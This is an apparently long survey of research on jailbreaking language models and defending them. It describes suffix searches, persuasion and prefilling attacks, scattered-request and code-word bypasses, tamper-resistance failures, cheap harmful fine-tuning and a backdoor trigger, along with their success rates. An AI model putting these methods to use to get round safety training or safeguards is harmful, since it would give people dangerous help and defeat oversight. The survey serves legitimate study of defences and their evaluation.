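Translation looks like the best attack by two measures and the worst by the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The attacks had different numbers of tries, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them, but the differences within each row come from the scoring.

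The number of attempts matters as much. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each request 100 times, unchanged and with no attack. Every request got at least one reply that passed the phrase check, and half got at least one that the stricter judge rated a success.

Better judges still make errors that can change how attacks rank. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from a team led from Munich, compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. An attack that resubmits a request many times with small random changes had looked like the strongest on one model, but fell to last place after a correction for the judge's errors. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and they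 found about 78% of those harmless. The sample therefore lacked plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the study did not test the Llama 3 judge that JailbreakBench uses. The audit shows that judges fail on doubtful replies, which determine whether a new attack looks impressive.

How a judge is set up matters too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring methods, most of them built on the same underlying model. Their agreement with human labels differed widely, and the methods that split the decision into smaller questions did best. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) aims to specify the whole procedure in advance, from experimental design to grading, because such choices could still affect the previous version's results.

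### Newer models, and an old mistake

Gradient attacks look weaker on recent models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three open models and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of requests with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% with a Llama model of 1 billion, and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS model of 20 billion. On requests for harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS was 12.3%. The team attributes the decline to model size, but the models also come from three companies, and the team kept the search short to save computing.

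Transfer has also declined, at least in prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes built on a small Qwen model worked about a quarter to a third of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates apply only to existing attacks, and *Claudini* (2026) shows that AI agents now devise new attack algorithms that outperform human-designed ones.

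Schwinn and colleagues argue that a low attack success rate is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. An unlimited attack on an image classifier always succeeds, so if one fails, researchers know the test is faulty. That check doesn't work for text, because even unlimited automatic attacks often fail where a person succeeds. In JailbreakBench, for example, GCG succeeded 3% of the time on Llama 2, while an attack that combined a human-written template with random search succeeded 90% of the time. GCG's low rate therefore reflected the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the model.

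Schwinn and colleagues think the field is returning to a habit from earlier research on image models, when defences were published after weak tests, and that fewer people can now catch the errors. Large models are expensive to retest, and closed ones change without notice. Some closed models began to resist the adversarial suffixes of 2023 soon after publication, and outsiders could not tell whether the companies had fixed the weakness or only blocked the known attack. Schwinn and colleagues would prefer academics to work on open models, with attack goals that can be checked without a judge. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret phrase, and researchers could then compare how often different search methods extract the key.

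They also raise the main objection to their own proposal, that real attackers do not play such games. People working by hand found that simply rewording a harmful request could get past most leading models, a weakness the automatic attacks had missed. A hidden key would show which search program is better, but it would not have revealed that weakness.

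## Defences against jailbreaks and how they fail

Defences against jailbreaks can act on the prompt, the model's internals, its training data, or its replies. University groups worked mostly on prompts and models, while companies that run their own chatbots have also added checks on replies. Most university defences did well in their inventors' tests, but many failed once other researchers designed attacks to beat them.

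### Checking and rewriting the prompt

About five weeks after the Carnegie Mellon suffix attack appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, a mostly Maryland team, tested some simple defences against it in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), borrowing ideas from work on image classifiers. One defence is a filter that uses the fact that the suffixes are gibberish. It measures how surprising a prompt is by averaging −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability that a language model gives each one, and rejects the prompt if the average is above a threshold. (The exponential of this average is called perplexity.) If each token has a probability of about 0.2, the average is 1.6, while a string of tokens with probabilities of 0.0001 scores 9.2.

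The filter caught nearly every prompt with a suffix on five open models, but it also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and about 9% when it scored the text in chunks of ten tokens. The team thought this rate was too high for a product and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of refusing them.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that both work and look natural. In the team's tests, the search program could not do both well. Only about 20% of the 20-token suffixes got past the chunked filter, and weighting the search more heavily toward natural text made the attack useless. Of the 10-token suffixes, 32% got past.

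Another defence asks ChatGPT to reword each prompt, which usually drops the adversarial suffix. On Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests with no suffix. On Alpaca, the rate only fell from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests that had no suffix. Rewording also lowered Vicuna's score for answer quality by about 10%. An attacker who has the rewording model's weights can get around this defence. In a test that used Llama 2 to reword prompts, one input made it return a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

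The mildest defence splits tokens at random, so that "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". This cut the attack's success on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it raised the success of harmful requests made without the attack from 6% to 11%. The model seems to have learned to refuse harmful requests mainly when they are split into tokens in the usual way.

In computer vision, attackers who knew about defences like these beat them quickly. Jain and colleagues concluded that text was different, at least for now, because the programs that search for attacks were slow and weak. They proposed judging a defence partly by how much computing it forces the attacker to use. This reasoning only covers attacks that need a search with heavy computing. PAIR, which uses one model to generate prompts that persuade another to comply, needs few queries and produces prompts in plain English.

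### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a defence from Penn, adapts the method of classifying many noisy copies of an image. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and collects the model's replies. A judge program marks which replies are jailbreaks. If more than half are, the system returns one of them; otherwise it returns a harmless one.

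The method works on suffixes because they are fragile. When the team replaced 10% of a suffix's characters at random, the attack success rate fell below 1%. One altered copy may still fail to stop an attack, and the vote reduces that risk. Suppose the system makes ten copies and each has a 0.2 chance of still being jailbroken. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least six are jailbroken is

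Σₖ₌₆¹⁰ C(10, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.006

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of ten. An attack that would get past a single altered copy 20% of the time gets past the vote about 0.6% of the time.

The random changes are independent, because the software draws them separately for each copy. But the 0.2 chance that a copy is jailbroken depends on the prompt, which the attacker chooses. If the 20% is an average over many prompts, a fifth of which survive every change while the rest survive none, the vote blocks no additional attacks and the attack still succeeds 20% of the time. An attacker who knows about the vote will look for prompts that survive the changes. If each copy has a 0.8 chance of being jailbroken, the attack gets past the vote 97% of the time, compared with 80% without a vote.

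Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for SmoothLLM, but it assumes that an attack fails whenever a certain number of its characters change. The noise certificates for images assume only a limit on the attack's size. SmoothLLM cut the success of suffix attacks from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2 to less than 1% on both. It was less effective against PAIR, whose made-up stories can still lead a model into answering after a few typos. The defence cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

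The team also tried an adaptive attack. Random character changes give no usable gradient, so the team ran the suffix search on a smoother stand-in for the defended model and then tested the resulting suffixes on the real one. They worked no better than ordinary suffixes. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the test used the kind of attack the defence handles best.

Running ten altered copies of a prompt takes ten times the computing for each reply, although even two copies cut the attack success rate on Vicuna from 98% to about 14%. Altered prompts are also harder for the model to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Heavier changes sometimes appeared to make the defence worse, because the model replied that the question made no sense and the judge counted that as a jailbreak. *Defending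 Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a version that rewrites the prompt while keeping its meaning, instead of adding typos. In tests on three models and three attacks, this version balanced robustness and usefulness better than earlier defences.

### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

By then other researchers had automated attacks that produce natural-looking text, which gets past perplexity filters. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues at Harvard and Maryland wanted a guarantee that would also cover attacks nobody had invented yet. Their paper, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), builds one from a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as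 20 tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

The proof takes one step. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, it catches the attack, whatever the added tokens are. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which anyone can measure without running an attack. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. A small classifier that the team trained reached 100% on 120 test requests, but that is probably too high for other kinds of requests, because its training requests came from the same collection as the test requests.

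An attacker can also put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end of the prompt, which requires many more checks. For a 30-token prompt, checking for up to 20 tokens at the end takes 21 runs of the filter, while checking for a block of that length anywhere in the prompt takes up to 600. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, checking for up to six takes 768,212 runs. The team's small classifier needed 28 seconds per prompt for the six-token case.

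Each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged one fragment in a thousand, and its errors were independent, 600 checks would flag 45% of harmless prompts. To avoid this, the team trained the classifier on fragments of harmless prompts. It still labelled about 98% of whole harmless prompts correctly when checking for inserted blocks. With Llama 2 as the filter, accuracy dropped faster as the blocks got longer.

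The filter needs this protection because a version of the suffix search aimed at the small classifier reduced its detection rate to zero with 12 tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened prompts brought the rate back above 90%. This took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt but came without a guarantee.

The certificate covers attacks that add tokens to a request the filter already detects. It doesn't cover attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR, because erasing tokens from the reworded prompt won't recover the original.

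### Changing the model

Prompt filters do not reduce a model's ability to write harmful text. Jain and colleagues tried to change the model itself by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to its training data, but suffix attacks still succeeded about 95% of the time. Proper adversarial training would need new attacks at every training step, and finding a single suffix could take hours.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried a defence that doesn't require training on attacks. The team, from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and Gray Swan AI, included three of the suffix attack's inventors. They reasoned that people can ask for harmful text in endless ways, but the activations behind a harmful answer are much the same however someone obtained it. So they trained the model to disrupt those activations.

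The training uses a frozen copy of the original model and two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, usually without the requests that led to them, so that the model doesn't simply refuse. The other contains ordinary conversations, proper refusals, and harmless questions that sound harmful. The loss has a term for each:

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖g − g′‖

Here h and h′ are the original and the new model's activations on a harmful reply, and g and g′ are their activations on ordinary text. The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If h is (3, 4) and h′ is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so training pushes h′ away from h. Once h′ reaches (4, −3), at right angles to h, the cosine is 0 and the "max(0, …)" step (ReLU) stops the push. The second term penalises any change on ordinary text. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and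 ends with equal weight on both. Afterwards, if the model begins a harmful reply, its activations move away from the ones it would need to continue.

The team tested the method with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in ten settings, one of them with no attack. The figures are attack success rates:

| Attack | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
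|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search (GCG) | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The models scored almost as well as before on standard tests. Llama 3's conversation score, for example, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. But on real user conversations, Llama 3 wrongly refused 6.2% of requests, up from 2.2%, and Mistral wrongly refused 3.4%, up from 2.0%. The team limited its claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce.

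Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that the original test had been too weak. One of the ten attack settings, which gave the model raw numbers in place of tokens, had succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Schwinn raised that to 100% with a few simple changes to the attack, but accepted that the result might not carry over to realistic attacks, which have to use text.

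### Changing what the model learns from

Some researchers start with the training text, because a model can only be made to reveal what it has learned. In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Carnegie Mellon that included Robey and Kolter scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of it. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful pages to explain the subject and its dangers. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short essays on why the request was wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages.

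All the models then had ordinary safety training, after which they refused nearly every harmful request. To see how deep this went, the team fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and tested it again:

| Training text | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
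| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | About 8% |

Removing all harmful material from the training data made the result worse, probably because the model never saw such material handled properly. The warning tags also help while the model is writing a reply, because the software can drop the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. Adding the tags only during later fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%.

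The models did about as well as an ordinary one on standard tests. But the requests came from standard collections, so these figures measure how well refusals survive harmless fine-tuning and are weak evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker. The models were also tiny by commercial standards. More recently, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supported the approach by showing that adding synthetic text to the initial training improved behaviour beyond what later safety training achieved, with a slight loss of general ability.

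### When the attacker knows the defence

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Northeastern and elsewhere published the broadest test so far of such defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). They took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method they expected to work. The automatic attacks proposed prompts, scored the results, and used the scores to propose better prompts. Some followed gradients, some trained an attacker model by rewarding its successes, and some used a language model to mutate the most promising prompts. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. They checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacks hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring.

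| Type of defence | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt (3 defences) | More than 95% success against all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | 100% against circuit breakers, 96% or more against the others |
| Separate filter models (4) | More than 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Secret checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about (2) | One bypassed in every case; 76% against the other, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

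This attack on circuit breakers used ordinary text, so it avoids the objection to Schwinn's test. The original figures are still correct, because the model did resist the attacks its designers tried, but those attacks were a poor guide to what a better attacker could do. Most of the other defences concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but their designers made the same mistake of testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search that took no account of the defence.

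Human attackers, taken together, still beat the programs. In a subset of the tests, they succeeded every time, while the mutation search succeeded 69% of the time. That compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the computing an attacker can use. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day, whereas Jain's team had counted it in a defence's favour if breaking it took a lot of computing. The right standard depends on the harm. A day of computing would not stop a serious attacker who wants help with a biological weapon. For rude or mildly dangerous replies, a filter that stops casual users has some value, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one limited part of a larger defence.

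### A public contest against agents

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already crowdsourced attacks on commercial models. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as an assistant with access to medical records. The agents' tools were also simulated, so no attack did real damage. Automated judges scored the attempts, and people at the institute reviewed appeals.

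More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke every type of rule it was tested on at least once. The organizers also measured the share of sessions in which an attack succeeded:

| Rule the agent broke | Attacker talks to the agent | Attacker hides instructions in data |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping information confidential | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Not producing banned content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Not taking forbidden actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
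| All rules | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Claude models resisted attacks best, but the organizers found little connection between a model's capability and its robustness. GPT-4.5, for example, was not proportionally more robust than the much smaller GPT-4o. Attacks that worked on the strongest models also tended to work on the weaker ones.

The organizers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. The models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules after one attempt, and most broke nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Because the organizers picked attacks that had already worked, the figures measure how easily attacks can be reused, not how often an average attack succeeds.

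### Layers of safeguards at companies

Companies can put several checks around a model and update them when someone finds a way through. Anthropic's system uses classifiers, models trained to recognise dangerous conversations, and concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version, which checked prompts and replies separately, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text, or by having the model answer in code words that looked harmless by themselves.

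Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this with a classifier that reads each reply together with the prompt. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier design. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier needed about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the team added a smaller one to screen conversations first. If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per conversation and the small one a third of a unit, checking everything with the small one and passing the most suspicious 10% to the large one uses about 0.43 units per conversation on average.

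The final version of Anthropic's system also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's own activations and need almost no compute. Zou and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2024. Their probes cut attack success on Llama 3 from 32.6% to between 7% and 9% on average, but only against attackers who did not know about the probes. Combining probes with the other classifiers let the system run on one-fortieth of the compute that the single large classifier needed, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary conversations.

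In more than 1,700 hours of paid attempts, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of old attacks, but it is narrow because Anthropic ran it on its own system and on one group of subjects. Experts outside the paid programme found such methods for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

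Jailbreaks also lower the quality of the model's answers. Two that split text into pieces and disguised it cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. The team warns that the gap between the two lower scores suggests better attacks may reduce quality less.

The strength of safeguards varied widely between companies in 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organization FAR.AI measured what it cost to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It found that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use.

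All of these safeguards run on the companies' servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and, as Jain and colleagues pointed out in 2023, remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

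## Why fine-tuning undoes safety training

Businesses fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as summarising documents in a house style, and most want to keep the safety training. In 2023 Meta recommended fine-tuning its open Llama 2 models for particular products, and OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with customers supplying the examples and OpenAI keeping the weights. Xiangyu Qi, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson at Princeton (Henderson was still at Stanford for the first study) and their colleagues showed how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training and proposed an explanation.

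### A handful of examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model directly on its weights. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the team reported the share that scored 5.

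They tried three kinds of training data. The first was a small set of harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was ten examples with no harmful content that taught the model to see itself as wholly obedient. The third was Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
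| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly had smaller effects, but these matter more for ordinary customers, who could lose much of a model's safety training without noticing.

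The team then tested defenses a company could use. OpenAI's filter for training data let all 100 harmful examples through. A stricter filter built on GPT-4 caught all 100 but none of the ten obedience examples. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut the rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, but adding 1,000 refusals to the Alpaca data only cut it from 31.8% to 22.1%. Testing the finished model can also miss the problem. When the team trained a backdoor into GPT-3.5, the model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests but 63.3% of requests that contained the secret trigger.

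### Safety a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which won an outstanding paper award at the 2025 ICLR conference, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced this weakness to the first few tokens of the answer. Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the team asked how much of the model's safety came from those openings alone.

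The researchers took base models, which have had no safety training, and wrote the start of each reply for them. Without a prewritten start, Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore look successful after changing little more than the opening of a model's replies.

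To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a harmful answer. They gave both models the same request and the same answer so far, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the chat model gives to token i, and qᵢ is the base model's. The KL divergence, D, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the only possible tokens are "I" and "Sure". If the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, D is 1.76. If the chat model gives them 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives each 0.5, D is only 0.02. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

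Safety training puts little pressure on a model to change anything beyond the start of its answers. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token, so training can bring it to zero by cutting the first to zero, even if the second stays at 1. Human-written training examples don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also rarely produces the later harmful text that further training would penalise.

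An attacker who can write the start of the reply skips the part that safety training changed. Llama 2 produced a harmful completion 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Suffix attacks such as GCG exploit the same weakness by trying to make the model begin its reply agreeably.

Fine-tuning also changes the opening of a response fastest. When the team trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens produced the largest errors and so the largest gradients. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, and to 87.9% after six. Harmless data can have a similar effect, because the chat model has learned to begin helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in most task datasets have no such opening. Training on summaries of conversations raised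 the rate to 22.1% after ten updates, but only to 25.5% after more than 600.

### Two remedies

As a first remedy, the team trained the model to recover from a harmful opening. They built 256 examples in which a harmful request is followed by up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then, abruptly, by a refusal. Half the time they left out the harmful part, and they mixed in ordinary questions to preserve the model's other behaviour. Afterwards, writing the first five tokens of Llama 2's answer worked 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%, and GCG's success on the AdvBench requests fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate in a comparison of answer quality fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a different training method to strengthen the suppression of unsafe text 20 to 100 tokens into an answer, and its models also resisted attacks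 that supply the opening.

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the customer's examples. The new version multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + (p / p₀)^β)

where p is the token's current probability, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β sets how strictly to hold the model in place. At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once training has made a token ten times likelier than it was, w drops to 0.02 if β is 2, but only to 0.89 if β is 0.1. The team used larger values for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening of an answer soon stops changing while the rest keeps learning. They also made the first few updates smaller than usual.

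The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2, which started at 1.5% or less:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, with smaller first updates | Ordinary, after recovery training | Protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Obedience examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
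| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Only protecting the opening tokens worked well against harmful data. With harmless data, smaller first updates alone did nearly as much, which suggests that much of the accidental damage comes from a few oversized steps at the start of training. The protection lowered accuracy in school mathematics (37.4% instead of 41.7%). Applying the strict setting to every token almost completely stopped the harmful examples from working but left the model with 2.1% accuracy in mathematics. The method works only if the person doing the training uses it, so a company can impose it on its customers, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

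### The weights that safety depends on

Another Princeton team tried to locate safety training in a model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in Llama 2's chat models by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the weight were zero. In the spam filter described earlier, the weight of 2 on the number of links has a gradient of 3 for a message with three links, so it scores 6. Setting that weight to zero actually lowers the output by 5, because the result of the "max(0, …)" step can't go below zero.

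The researchers scored how much each weight mattered for refusals and for ordinary instructions, then selected those that mattered only for refusals, about 3% of the total. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. When the researchers instead removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%.

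Freezing the few weights that safety seems to depend on mostly failed to protect it during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with 67% of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the original safety mechanism. Their rates look high partly because they scored replies by checking for refusal phrases.

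### Claims of tamper resistance

Some researchers tried to build safeguards into a model's weights that fine-tuning could not remove. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations on harmful material into random noise. In its developers' tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR first scrambles what a model knows about a dangerous subject and then trains it against simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, called it the first method to prove robust under the tests considered.

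In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) at Princeton and Google repeated the tests on the models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had released. The original RepNoise test always presented its training examples in the same order. When the team shuffled them and ran the attack five times, the worst runs at two of the three training speeds left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. TAR's developers had tested it with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where random guessing scores 25%. For each of three attacks those developers had used, the best of five runs scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. Attackers can rerun a failed attack, so a defence that holds only on average gives little security.

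The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on the standard test but over 45% when the same questions were asked in the model's usual chat format, so the knowledge was still there. Its developers found that they had mixed biology texts into the data meant to preserve normal behaviour, and they released a corrected version. This fixed the problem, but the new version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% in school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects, 32.2% against 22.2% on one test set.

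Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand. They compare this to the rating of physical safes, some of which are certified to resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about this kind of defence. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test covering nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models.

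### Does the shallow explanation hold up?

In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly by letting the original model write the first 15 tokens of each reply and the fine-tuned model write the rest. If earlier attacks with harmless-looking data worked only by changing the opening, this should stop them. It largely did, cutting their success rates on open Llama and Gemma models from 37–73% to 10–17%. The team then designed an attack that acts later in the reply, which the protected opening barely affected. It succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude 3 Haiku, up from 9% and 1% before fine-tuning. OpenAI paid them a bounty for reporting it. So the Princeton account describes the attacks of 2023 well, but protecting the opening does not make fine-tuning safe.

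In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning does more damage when the data resembles the refusals used in safety training. They trained their own versions of Llama 2 on refusals chosen to be as similar or as dissimilar as possible to the later fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the models trained on 5,000 similar refusals gave harmful answers 44.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% for those trained on dissimilar ones. The gap was widest, at 10.33 points, when the team also mixed refusals into the fine-tuning data. Training on all 7,700 refusals brought the rate down to 32.3%, so in this test the number of refusals mattered more than their similarity to the fine-tuning data. Choosing dissimilar refusals gave no protection when the models were fine-tuned on explicitly harmful examples.

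A different Princeton group proposed a mathematical reason. A model has billions of weights, and safety seems to depend on a few directions among them. If it depends on 100 directions out of seven billion, a random update should put only about one part in 70 million of its squared length into them, and fine-tuning for an unrelated task should be harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training does not stay on its initial course. Even if the first updates avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the fine-tuning task can bend the path towards them. Under their assumptions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as

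λγ²t⁴

where t is training time, λ is how steeply safety falls along the sensitive directions, and γ is how strongly the path bends. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16.

The proof assumes that the original model meets its safety goals perfectly, and it covers only the beginning of fine-tuning. It also doesn't fully fit the 2024 experiments. Making the first updates smaller barely shortens a run of more than 600 updates, so the formula gives little reason to expect a large benefit. Yet in the experiments, smaller first updates cut the damage from fine-tuning on conversation summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%. Curvature may still explain part of the damage, but the size of the first updates seems to have mattered more in that case.

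Some of the measured damage to safety may come from errors in automatic judging. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four small open models on five harmless datasets and tracked both task accuracy and safety (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge marked many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. This raised one Qwen model's measured harmfulness from 27.0% to 48.7%.

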